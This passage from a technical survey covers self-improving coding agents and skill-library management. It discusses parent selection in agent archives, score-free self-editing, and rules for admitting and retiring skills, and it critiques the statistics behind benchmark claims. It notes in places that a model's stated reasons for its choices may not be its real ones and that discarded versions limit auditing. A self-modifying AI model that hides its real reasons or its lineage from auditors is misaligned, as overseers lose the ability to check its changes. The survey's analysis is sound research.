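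The improvements were mostly sensible engineering. The editor could now show a range of lines and replace an exact string, and the agent made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. These changes also helped on tasks that were not used in the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

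Changing the model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues switched the agent evolved on Polyglot to a Claude model, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 percentage points with 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with 3.7. Each lead is about three of the benchmark's 225 exercises, too few to support their claim that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench result supports that claim much better.

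### How much the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues reran the search with parts of it removed. One version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. Another kept the archive but had the original agent make every edit. A third, called greedy, always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
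| No archive, latest agent only | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The second row is unfair to simpler methods because it compares the archive with a loop that always builds on its latest version. Such a loop applies no selection. It keeps a child that scores worse than its parent and cannot return to an earlier version. Almost nobody would choose to run a loop like this, so the comparison does not show that an archive is indispensable.

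The greedy version is a stronger competitor. It copies the rule of *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, in which the best agent so far reads the archive and writes the next version. (In that system, "best" is a weighted score of benchmark performance at 0.5, time at 0.25 and money at 0.25.) The full system beats the greedy version by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. The Polyglot lead is just four of 50 tasks, but three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the greedy version's 30.0% is well below the full system's normal range. How much greedy runs vary is unknown, and they may vary more because each run builds only on its best agent so far.

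The family tree of the SWE-bench winner may show why spreading the choice across the archive helps. Two of its ancestors, made at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a greedy search would have passed over both. Chance may explain part of those drops, given the size of the test, and a greedy search might have reached 50% another way. Still, the drops resemble the one in the search-tool example, where a change that lowered the score led to a better version.

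When Zhang and colleagues later removed the archive from *Hyperagents*, median scores fell on both of its tasks. Together, these results are fairly good evidence for keeping old versions and sometimes building on one that isn't the best. They provide little evidence about the particular selection formula, because none of these experiments compared it with, for example, a plain random draw from the better half of the archive.

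The extra exploration also cost money. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each of the first two cut-down versions. Zhang and colleagues gave the methods the same number of iterations but did not equalize their budgets.

### The same agent with 2026 models

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) took the machine's published starting agent, changed how it loads instructions and calls the model, and tested it on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Half of these were the tasks the original search had used to score its agents. Before any search, the agent solved 75.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 81.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Better models thus improved a simple harness's score more than two weeks of evolution had in 2025. Some of the rise may come from memory, because the tasks are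 public and Zhang and colleagues already thought models had likely trained on them.

The change matters for anyone who copies the parent formula. In 2025, scores fell on the steep part of the curve, which separated good agents from bad ones. Today's scores fall where the curve is nearly flat. An agent at 75% gets a score factor of 0.92, and one at 87% gets 0.98. Selection then depends almost entirely on the number of children an agent has, and the search hardly favours better agents. To restore that preference, an operator would have to move the curve's midpoint up or switch to harder tasks.

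### Judging a version by its descendants

A benchmark score measures how well a version does the tasks. The best version to build on is the one whose descendants turn out best, which may not be the one with the highest score. For example, one agent may solve a few extra tasks through a tangled workflow that every later edit breaks, while a lower-scoring agent has clean file tools that later versions can extend.

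In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues call a version's potential for further self-improvement its metaproductivity, and report that benchmark scores do not match it well. Their system instead estimates metaproductivity from the version's clade, meaning the version and all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley used "clade" for a branch of the tree of life.

Suppose version A has passed 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants have passed 8 of 30. Version B has passed 10 of 20 and its descendants 24 of 30. On their own scores, A leads by 0.60 to 0.50. But A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has passed 20 of 50 tasks (0.40), while B's has passed 34 of 50 (0.68). B is the better parent by this measure, and the system would almost certainly choose it.

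The choice stays slightly random. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule, which their own system also uses. For a clade with s passes and f failures, the system draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f))

and builds on the version with the highest draw. This distribution centres on a value close to the clade's pass rate and gets narrower as results accumulate. The constant κ controls how fast it narrows. With κ = 1, A would beat B about one time in 500. With κ = 0.1, it would win roughly one time in six. The technique, known as Thompson sampling, gives little-tested versions a real chance because their draws vary more. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula has nothing comparable.

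Descendants are also in the draw. If a single child of B accounts for B's 24 passes out of 30, that child's own clade has a rate of 0.80, and the system will usually build on the child rather than B. This reduces a problem with clade scores, that a mediocre ancestor gets credit for one very good descendant. A new version has no descendants yet, so its clade score is just its own score, and the method has no more information about it than the older method does.

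The system chooses which version to test next with a separate draw of the same kind, but based on each version's own results. Between A and B, the next test task would go to A about 73% of the time, while B remains the favoured parent. Testing happens one task at a time, so a weak version can drop out after a handful of tasks. The system makes a new version whenever N^α ≥ V, where N is the number of task runs so far and V is the number of versions; otherwise it tests an existing one. If α were 0.5, a tree of ten versions would get its eleventh after 100 task runs and its twelfth after 121.

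In their theoretical argument for the method, Wang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true metaproductivity of every version could simulate the behaviour of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate metaproductivity from the descendants it happens to have made, so the theorem supports the choice of metaproductivity as the target more than the accuracy of the method.

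*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another way to save on tests. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a reviewer agent gives an early signal on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation runs. The reviewer evolves together with the coding agent, which gives an auditor another evolving judge to check.

### Keeping different kinds of version

A search can also protect variety directly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 as a successor to FunSearch, stores each program and its scores in a database. The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island models like FunSearch's to keep good programs of different kinds. To make a new program, AlphaEvolve picks one stored program as the parent and includes some others in the prompt as inspiration.

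A scheme like this needs a way to tell when two programs differ. For a function that packs boxes, comparing length or running time may be enough. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) argue that such measures work poorly for a whole harness. Two harnesses can behave alike even if most of their code differs, and changing one sentence in a prompt can alter everything the agent does. They found almost no relation between how much two harnesses' code differed and how much their scores differed.

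Harmony Harness therefore keeps different versions for different strengths. It evolves agents that write code and scores each agent on function (whether its code passes its tests) and security (whether it withstands known attacks). The designers choose a set of weightings of the two scores, from mostly function to mostly security. For each weighting, the system keeps one incumbent, which is normally the parent of the next child for that weighting.

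A child replaces an incumbent if it has a lower value of

g = max(w₁ × (best function so far − function), w₂ × (best security so far − security))

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The value is the larger of the two weighted shortfalls. Suppose the best scores so far are 0.80 for function and 0.90 for security, and the incumbent for equal weights has 0.70 on both. Its shortfalls are 0.10 and 0.20, so g = 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. A child with 0.66 for function and 0.82 for security has g = 0.07 and replaces it.

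Suppose a child scores 0.79 for function and 0.66 for security. Its average, 0.725, is higher than the incumbent's 0.70, so a rule based on averages would accept it. But its security shortfall gives it g = 0.12, so the rule based on g rejects it. The same child can still win a position with different weights. With 0.9 for function and 0.1 for security, it has g = 0.024 and replaces an incumbent that scores 0.75 and 0.60 and has g = 0.045. A child competes only for neighbouring weightings and can replace at most two incumbents, so one lucky version cannot take over every position.

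Yu and colleagues compared acceptance rules on the 30 search tasks of a secure-coding benchmark, with three runs for each. Their rule ended with working, secure code on 76.7% of tasks and a weighted average ended with 70.0%, a difference of two tasks in 30. Other parts of their system, Harmony Harness, seem to have mattered more. It keeps general components apart from benchmark-specific ones and assembles a suitable harness for each task. Without these two features, the same rule reached only 63.3%.

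Yu and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with function and security combined into one score. Its security score rose by 20.0 points on the search tasks but did not improve on held-out tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 on the held-out tasks. For the same reason as before, this is evidence for Harmony Harness as a whole, not for its trade-off rule alone. The benchmarks are also not an ideal test of such a rule, because they found that better harnesses often improved function and security together.

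Keeping a fixed number of incumbents limits the size of the search, but if the replaced versions are discarded, auditors can't trace how the current ones developed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, by contrast, preserves the line of descent of every working agent. An operator whose search keeps only incumbents should store the replaced versions separately, even if the search never uses them again.

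### Learning from other lineages

In all of these systems, discoveries can remain confined to one branch of the tree. If one branch produces a good search tool and another produces a good file editor, each has to develop the other's tool independently.

The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine but changes what the editing agent sees. The older systems base each change on one failed task. Liu and colleagues add two kinds of edit. One shows the agent its own records from two tasks and asks it to find a pattern. The other shows it how an agent from a different lineage handled the same task. No code passes between the lineages, so the editing agent has to work out what the other agent did better and write its own version.

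Liu and colleagues argue that comparing failed tasks helps an agent work out which capability it lacks. Suppose one failed task needs capabilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, another needs 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the agent lacks only 3. From the first failure alone, a random guess at the cause is right one time in four. Both failures together leave only 3 and 4, so a guess is right half the time. This works if the two failures have the same cause, which the agent cannot know beforehand. In their computer simulations, Liu and colleagues set the size of the advantage themselves, so the simulations show what follows from a better diagnosis but cannot establish that real agents make one.

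In experiments with real agents using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The comparison also affects selection, because the new version joins the lineage of the agent that needed help. The agent that supplied the example gets no credit in its own clade score, so a version that is useful mainly as a source of examples will look unproductive.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), by Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, treats a group of agents as the unit that evolves. The agents share their experience, and better ones can guide the repair of faulty ones. Weng and colleagues report on the project's website that their method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for earlier self-evolving methods, and 88.3% on Polyglot, against 68.3%. They compare methods at the same number of evolved agents, but reading other agents' records also takes computation,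 so the methods may differ in total computation.

The model can also choose which version to build on. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), the model reads the scores and history of earlier versions, picks one, and writes down its reason, the improvement it predicts and what result would prove that prediction wrong. This gives an auditor a stated reason for each choice, although it may not be the real one. With a frozen DeepSeek model, the system gained between 15 and 39 points on four text-based games. It gained nothing on NetHack, a much harder game where the model was too weak to produce useful feedback.

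Zhou also cites an evaluation in which harness evolution sometimes did no better than simple test-time scaling, which gives the unmodified agent more computation per task. If this is common, selecting among versions may not be worth the resources it takes.

### Searching without scores

SelfSearch directly challenges scored selection by using no benchmark results while it searches. It runs two lineages side by side for ten generations. In each generation, an agent receives an editable copy of its own code and the complete records of the previous generation's two editing sessions, including reasoning, tool calls with their results, and the changes made. The agent looks for where those sessions went badly and fixes the cause. Agents in one lineage are told to add missing capabilities, and those in the other are told to get better at changing their approach when something fails. The edited copy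 always becomes the next parent in its lineage.

The original agent starts by editing itself once under each instruction. Yang and colleagues discard the edits but keep the records of these two sessions, so that the agent has something to learn from at the start.

The DeepSeek run shows how the method can correct a mistake without a score. In generation 5, one lineage shortened long lines in its search results by cutting out the middle, which sometimes removed the text it was searching for. In generation 6, the other lineage read the record of that change and wrote a version that centred each excerpt on the match. In generation 7, the first lineage reproduced the fault and then adopted the fix. Agents may run local checks of this kind, which partly replace the benchmark used in other systems.

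Yang and colleagues compared SelfSearch with two searches that each made ten revisions and scored every revision on ten SWE-bench tasks. Linear search always edited the latest version, while archive search alternated between editing the highest-scoring version and editing one drawn at random from all earlier versions. Both submitted the revision with the highest score, whereas SelfSearch submitted the last agent of each lineage. They then tested the submitted agents on 110 other SWE-bench tasks.

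| Method | Solved with GPT-5.6 | Search cost | Solved with DeepSeek V4 | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 84 (76.4%) | none | 90 (81.8%) | none |
| Linear search | 85 (77.3%) | $12.35 | 90 (81.8%) | $8.59 |
| Archive search | 84 (76.4%) | $7.53 | 95 (86.4%) | $7.90 |
| SelfSearch, capability lineage | 86 (78.2%) | $6.52 for both lineages | 96 (87.3%) | $4.03 for both lineages |
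| SelfSearch, adaptive lineage | 83 (75.5%) | | 96 (87.3%) | |

In this comparison, SelfSearch matched the scored searches and cost less. On 60 further tasks in other programming languages, its better lineage tied with the better of the scored searches under both models. But the DeepSeek capability agent, which tied for best in the table, solved 66.7% of those tasks, compared with 68.3% for the starting agent.

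### What 110 tasks can show

With the GPT models, each of the five agents solved between 83 and 86 tasks. These results give no reason to prefer one method over another, or to search at all.

The DeepSeek results look more promising, but the numbers are small. All agents faced the same tasks, so two agents can be compared only on tasks that one solved and the other failed. On the full set of 120 tasks, Yang and colleagues' figures imply that the evolved capability agent solved nine tasks that the starting agent failed, and failed three that the starting agent solved. If the changes had made no difference, each agent would have been equally likely to win each of those 12 tasks, and a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time. The clearest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where the GPT capability agent won 16 tasks and lost six.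 Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time, and this was the best result from a dozen such comparisons.

SelfSearch and archive search differ by one task under DeepSeek. If those two agents also disagreed on 12 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √12 ≈ 3.5 tasks, or about three points. SelfSearch could then be anywhere from about five points worse than archive search to seven points better, so "matched" here means that a very large difference is unlikely. Detecting a true two-point difference four times in five would take about 2,000 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

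Testing on more tasks would not show how much the results depend on luck in the search. Yang and colleagues ran one search per method for each model, and a second search might have produced a different agent. They say that further work should examine how consistent the gains are across independent searches. Their tests of why SelfSearch works have the same limitation. Removing the session records, or having the original agent make every edit, lowered the average by two to three points, or two to four tasks in 120.

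The scored searches were also weak examples of selection by score. Each chose among its versions using ten tasks, and in the later evaluation the starting agent already solved six of them with GPT and eight with DeepSeek. An agent that solves 80% of tasks on average will pass all ten about one time in nine, so among ten such agents, at least one will probably get a perfect score by luck. The experiment therefore compares no selection with very little selection, and it can't settle whether careful selection is worthwhile.

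The SelfSearch results suggest that the first improvements don't need a benchmark. By the third generation, every SelfSearch lineage had written a tool to replace exact text and one to view a range of lines. The Darwin Gödel Machine made much the same repairs to the same crude editor, but it scored every version. A capable model can identify a bad tool's faults by working with it. Scores are more likely to matter for later changes, which are less obvious, though nobody has tested this directly.

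Cost is also a weaker argument against scoring than it used to be. In 2025, running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At the average costs per task that Yang and colleagues report, testing 80 versions on 60 tasks each would cost about $46 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $103 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. That is many times what SelfSearch spent on its whole search, but it is a small price for a test that can reject a bad version. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with several generations of unscored editing between scored decisions.

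## Admitting, testing and retiring single tools and skills

The searches described so far keep or drop whole agents. A system with a skill library instead decides when to admit or remove each skill. Voyager admitted skills but never removed any, and many later systems work the same way.

### Why a growing library can get worse

A skill takes little space to store, but each one added to the library can keep the agent from retrieving another that it needs. Suppose the coding agent retrieves three skills per task by matching their descriptions to the bug report. Its library has a good skill for searching a repository, and the agent adds four narrower versions, each written after a failure in one project. All five descriptions match the next bug report, so search skills can fill all three places and exclude the skill that runs the project's tests.

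Single skills can grow in the same way. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for particular cells such as P6:Q6. Each rule came from a real failure, but most were useless for other spreadsheets. In *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build skill libraries over a series of tasks, the strongest libraries usually had one or a few skills that the agent kept revising. When an agent stored a wrong skill, it often repeated the error in later tasks.

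A skill can also fail without being edited, because something it depends on has changed. This is called skill drift. For example, a search skill fails if it uses a command option that a new release has removed. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts each skill's assumptions about outside services, packages and settings, and checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases without real drift, while 40% of the alarms from simpler automatic checks were false. With the strongest model, it detected 76% of known drift.

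*SkillOps* (2026) calls such defects technical debt, because a library can become harder to use even when each skill works on its own. Its rule-based maintenance needs almost no model calls. An agent using the maintained library completed 79.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, 8.8 percentage points more than the strongest baseline.

### The Library Drift experiment

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the decline in *Library Drift*. (They are a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) They start from a benchmark on which human-curated skills raised success by 16.2 points but model-written skills gave no improvement, which they attribute to poor library management. They define drift as the point where an agent does worse with its library than with no skills.

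The experiment drew on a set of 378 short Python tasks, excluding those that Claude Opus 4.7 solved five times out of five. Of the 100 tasks sampled from the rest, 60 were used to build the library and 40 to test it. The model had one attempt per task and could not run its code. Each condition had three runs of 100 rounds each.

In their system, Ratchet, the model first picks one skill or none for each task. When at least three failures share a pattern, it writes a new skill, following a fixed writing guide. Ratchet allows 50 active skills. After 100 trials, it retires a skill if

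(successes − failures) / trials ≤ −0.10

The table gives the change in the pass rate on the 40 test tasks between the first ten rounds and the last ten.

| Condition | Gain in points | Active skills at end | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 32.8 ± 1.8 | 50 | 89 |
| Skills written but never used | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 42 | 15 |
| Always use the top search result | 7.7 ± 6.5 | 42 | 69 |
| No writing guide | 18.7 ± 3.6 | 50 | 84 |
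| Retire after 20 trials, threshold 0 | −1.9 ± 1.0 | 2 | 51 |
| No merging of similar failure patterns | 37.4 ± 2.3 | 50 | 76 |
| No check for existing coverage | 36.3 ± 3.3 | 50 | 94 |
| Limit of 100 skills | 31.7 ± 11.0 | 100 | 55 |
| Writing guide revised every ten rounds | 37.2 ± 1.7 | 50 | 131 |

The full system's pass rate rose from about 26% to 58%, but the 40 test tasks were not fully separate from the search. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Ratchet*, a longer account of the same system: it restores an earlier library if the test score stays more than ten points below its best for five rounds. They also report a 22-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but that is the peak over 20 rounds, so luck inflates it.

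The experiment does not show that growth alone makes a library worse, because no condition let the library grow without limit. The highest limit, 100 skills, gave about the same average gain as a limit of 50, although individual runs ranged from 17 to 44 points. The experiment does show the danger of retiring skills too early. With a 20-trial minimum, only two skills survived and the gain disappeared. Zhang and colleagues call this active harm, but the score fell by only 1.9 points, which is less than one task in 40.

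The paper attributes the failure to unlucky results in small samples. Another possible cause is that the formula never compares the pass rate with a skill to the pass rate without it. A skill that raises the pass rate from 26% to 40% is very useful, yet its score is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, below both thresholds. The harsh rule would retire it at the first check about 87% of the time. The normal rule would probably retire it too, but only after 100 trials.

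The same gap weakens the proof that a size limit and a retirement threshold stop performance from falling far below the no-skill level. The proof assumes that the score estimates a skill's gain over using no skill. Even if it did, the guaranteed minimum here would be below zero, because it is 35 points lower than the no-skill pass rate.

### From a failed task to a library entry

Two other systems manage skills throughout their lifecycle. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) manages a skill library for a model whose weights stay fixed. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents TrackRL, which manages a library while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

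Voyager stored code that had succeeded, while these systems also learn from failures. SELM looks for patterns in both successes and failures. TrackRL gives a language model one failed attempt, along with a successful attempt at the same task if there is one, and has it identify where the failed attempt first went wrong. The model then writes one piece of advice for that moment and one for the task as a whole.

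The next step is a check for duplicates. SELM compares only names. TrackRL turns each skill's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and rejects a new skill if its similarity to an existing one is 0.90 or more. Duplicates crowd retrieval and also make measurement less reliable, because two copies with 50 trials each give less reliable estimates than one skill with 100. In Ratchet, removing either of the two duplicate checks did no harm. Zhang and colleagues think the writing guide already kept skills distinct, and expect the checks to matter in larger libraries.

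The system can then test a new skill before adding it to the library. TrackRL has no such test and relies on trials after adding the skill. SELM tests the whole library with the proposed changes, so it can catch a skill that works alone but interferes with others. *Skill-V* (2026) similarly checks revisions and accepts one only if the skill keeps its original purpose and does no worse on earlier evidence.

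### SELM's gate and graveyard

SELM keeps two numbers for each skill. Its confidence rises or falls by one when the model that edits the library votes for or against it. Its utility is a running average of the rewards on tasks where the agent retrieved it. With the default settings, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each training task, take the skills that belong to the task's category or to a general category. Rank them by 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × utility and put the top three in the agent's prompt.
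2. Run the agent and give each task a reward between 0 and 1, which can include credit for partial progress.
3. Pick up to 50 task records whose reward differs most from the average utility of the skills used.
4. Update each used skill's utility to 0.6 × its old utility + 0.4 × its average reward in this batch.
5. Have a model analyse the chosen records by category and propose up to five new skills and three edits, along with votes and deletions.
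6. Apply the proposals to a copy of the library and run it on a separate selection set. Keep the copy only if it scores higher than the current library. This is the validation gate.
7. At longer intervals, propose changes based on patterns that persist across batches, and put them through the same gate.
8. After each pass through the training tasks, move every skill with utility below 0.05 or confidence of zero or less to the graveyard. The agent can no longer retrieve it, and no new skill may use its name. Enforce the limits of 30 active skills and 50 in the graveyard.
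9. At the end, return the library that scored highest on the selection set.

If a skill has a utility of 0.40 and the next tasks that use it earn an average of 0.10, its utility falls to 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28. Even if every later task earned zero, its utility would take four more batches to fall below the threshold of 0.05. The threshold therefore removes only skills whose tasks nearly always fail, and most retirements result from the votes. In the run that Hu and colleagues describe in detail, all three skills in the graveyard were retired for low confidence.

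Step 8 removes skills without running the selection set again, so the gate does not cover retirement. The last removal comes after the last test, so the returned library may still include skills SELM has just retired. Anyone copying the algorithm should test the pruned library before using it.

Hu and colleagues compared SELM with seven alternatives and with using no skills. These are the results, in percent, with Claude Opus 4.6 and no harness.

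| Benchmark | No skills | Best alternative | SELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench (with partial credit) | 40.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| OfficeQA (questions on Treasury documents) | 45.3 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
| LiveMath | 35.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |

SELM's lead over the best alternative is small compared with the gain from having any well-maintained library. Inside Claude Code, a commercial harness, SELM ranked third on OfficeQA with Claude as the model and third on LiveMath with DeepSeek.

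In the ablation experiments on SpreadsheetBench, the full system scored 56.5%. Its score fell to 50.4% without the graveyard, 46.3% without utility scores and 42.5% without the gate. The last figure is below the 44.3% the model scored with no skills, so unchecked changes seem to have removed the library's whole benefit. Hu and colleagues give no error margins, so the graveyard's six-point effect is less certain.

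The graveyard of retired skills blocks only exact names, as the SELM paper acknowledges, so a bad skill can return under a new name. A good skill that SELM retired by mistake can also return this way if the model writes it again.

### Which skill deserves the credit

SELM gives every skill in the prompt the same reward. If the agent fixes a bug with a search skill, a testing skill and an irrelevant note about dates, the utility of all three moves towards the reward for a success. Zhu and colleagues call this free-riding. Task difficulty also distorts utility, since a useless skill that the agent retrieves for easy tasks can score higher than a good one that it retrieves for hard tasks. Hu and colleagues print three ordinary skills from one final library, with utilities of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.44. Such similar values may reflect the average difficulty of the tasks more than the skills themselves.

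One remedy is a knock-out test, in which one component is removed and the system is run again. This exposes free riders but undervalues skills that do the same job. Suppose an agent fixes 80% of certain bugs with one or both of two search skills, and 40% with neither. Removing one skill changes nothing, so each appears worthless, but retiring both would lower the fix rate to 40%. An operator should therefore retire one skill at a time and test again after each removal.

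Chance is a bigger problem. Suppose the agent succeeds in 14 of 20 trials with a skill and 12 of 20 without it. The gain is 10 points, and its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.15

or 15 points. The skill could easily be useless or harmful. For the gain to be twice its error, the error must fall to 5 points, which takes about 180 trials with the skill and 180 without. For a library of 30 skills, that is 10,800 runs if each skill has its own experiment. Even then, a skill with a true gain of 10 points would pass this standard only about half the time, because measured gains scatter around the true one.

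### Randomised trials during training

TrackRL gets its trials without extra runs. Reinforcement learning already has the model attempt each task several times, so TrackRL varies which skills the model sees in each attempt. One training step covers 16 tasks with eight attempts each:

1. Rank the relevant skills by relevance and utility, with a bonus for skills with few trials. Select up to three pieces of advice for the whole task and three for the current action.
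2. For each selected skill, flip a separate coin in each attempt to decide whether the model sees it. Keep one attempt free of all task-level advice and one free of all action-level advice.
3. For each skill and task, subtract the success rate without the skill from the rate with it. Average these differences over tasks to get the skill's utility, u. Give each a weight of n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of attempts with and without the skill, and discount older evidence by 2% per step.
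4. For task-level skills, also estimate the model's mastery, its success rate when it doesn't see the skill: (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2).
5. Ban a skill for good if u plus two standard errors is below zero. Later candidates that closely resemble it cannot enter.
6. Retire a task-level skill as absorbed if u is zero or less and mastery is clearly high. Mastery minus two standard errors must be at least 0.5 and at least the model's usual success rate on that type of task without such skills.
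7. Admit up to five new skills of each kind, written from failures on the tasks with the lowest success rates.
8. If there are more than 300 skills of one kind, evict those with u of zero or less, starting with the lowest. If none qualifies, let the library stay above the limit.
9. Update the model's weights.

Steps 5, 6 and 8 apply only to skills with at least ten comparisons, so every new skill has a protected trial period. If the model forgets what it learned, it will fail again, and those failures can lead to a new skill similar to a retired one.

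Suppose the model succeeds in four of five attempts at a task when given a skill, and in one of three without it. The difference is 47 percentage points, with a weight of 5 × 3 / 8 = 1.875. On another task, it succeeds in two of four attempts with the skill and two of four without it, which gives a difference of zero and a weight of 2. The skill's utility is (1.875 × 0.47 + 2 × 0) / 3.875, or about 0.23.

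Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and flipping a separate coin to include or leave out each skill keeps a skill from getting credit for the effects of others. But a skill's utility is still an average over attempts, and each of the other skills is missing from many of them. In the example of two interchangeable search skills, each would get a utility of about 20 points, although the agent needs only one. These scores keep the two from being retired together, but they also keep duplicates in the library.

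The ways of removing a skill require very different amounts of evidence. A skill is banned only after a clearly negative result, but TrackRL repeats the test at every step, so a neutral skill has many chances to fail by bad luck. A skill can be evicted for lack of space as long as its u is not positive. After ten comparisons of four attempts against four, with success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 11 points. A skill with a true gain of 5 points would then be open to eviction about one time in three. Zhu and colleagues report that eviction was the most common form of removal when training began from the basic model. That run had 14 retirements and 497 other deletions.

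TrackRL was tested on ALFWorld with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table shows success on familiar room layouts when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the skills. The last column gives results for the same trained model without its library.

| Method | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | n/a | 58.6% |
| SkillRL (never removes skills) | 62.1% | 42.1% |
| D2Skill (scores skills used together as a group) | 57.0% | 52.3% |
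| TrackRL | 78.1% | 72.7% |

The size of TrackRL's lead depends on the setting. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the skills, TrackRL beat D2Skill by 68.8% to 66.4%, a difference of three games out of 128. When the model had first trained on example solutions, the lead was two games. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps, training from the basic model with TrackRL completed 23.2% of the standard test tasks, compared with 15.5% for reinforcement learning alone from the same model.

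Turning off the separate tracking of each skill lowered ALFWorld success with the library from 78.1% to 61.7%. Keeping the tracking but never removing skills lowered it to 71.9%, a drop only slightly larger than its standard error. When the model trained without removals was tested without its library, its success rate was 53.1%, compared with 72.7% when skills were removed during training. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in the test games. It is more direct evidence against a library that only grows than anything in *Library Drift*, and it suggests that a model learns less itself when the skills it trains with are never removed. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so this result still needs to be replicated.

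### No gain does not mean the model has learned the skill

A skill's gain, the difference between a model's scores with and without it, can be zero for different reasons. If the model scores 95% on a task both ways, it has absorbed the skill and does not need it. If it scores 5% both ways, it cannot do the task reliably even with the skill. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, call the second skill uncovered and argue that it needs repair or a different model. A rule based only on gain cannot distinguish the two skills, even with more trials, because both gains are zero.

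Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating tasks for 1,251 public skills and running four open models with and without each skill. Their main analysis covers 844 skills. They also tested a published rule that retires any skill whose gain is within ten points of zero, simplified to use one task per skill. For their main model, the rule removed 57.5% of the uncovered skills.

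One proposed rule retires a skill only if the model scores at least 80% without it. This rule removed no uncovered skills, but it could not have, because an uncovered skill is defined as one where the model scores below 40% both with and without the skill. In a fairer test, the rules were applied on one task and the skill's state was judged on another. The gain rule then removed 45% of uncovered skills and the 80% rule removed 14%, based on just 29 decisions.

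A high score without the skill may also mean that the task was too easy, so Wang and colleagues trust such a score only if the skill raises another model's score on the same task by more than ten points. Only 53% of the tasks where the main model scored at least 80% without the skill met this condition.

None of these measures is very reliable from one task to another. When Wang and colleagues repeated the same task, scores without the skill had a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Across two different tasks for the same skill, the reliability of those scores fell to 0.41, and that of the gain was only 0.15. They also measured how well each rule's verdicts on the two tasks agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The 80% rule scored 0.42 and the gain rule 0.23, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.01 to 0.38.

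So 180 trials per arm on a single task would measure performance on that task precisely but would be a poor measure of the skill overall. Spreading trials over several tasks works better. Testing each skill once on three tasks put 11.4% of skills on the wrong side of the 80% line, compared with 16.1% when each skill was tested three times on one task.

A simple way to repair the gain rule is to check an absolute level of success along with the gain. When Wang and colleagues also required the model to score at least 70% with the skill, the rule removed no uncovered skills for any of the four models, and its kappa was 0.47. TrackRL's mastery condition is a similar check. On ALFWorld's hardest type of task, skills had zero utility but mastery was only 0.33, and TrackRL retired none of them as absorbed. TrackRL's eviction rule has no such condition.

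The choice of rule made no measurable difference to performance. On SkillsBench, deleting the 18 skills that the 80% rule retired changed the average reward by 0.2 points, and deleting the 31 that the gain rule retired changed it by 0.6, both well within the margin of error. Deleting every skill lowered the average reward by 19.1 points. The argument for the 80% rule therefore depends on which skills it removes and how consistently it chooses them.

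A verdict also applies to only one model. Verdicts on 37% of skills conflicted across the four models. Between 19% and 32% of the skills that a rule retired for one model clearly worked for another. A team that changes its model has to test its retired skills again.

### Rare but vital tools

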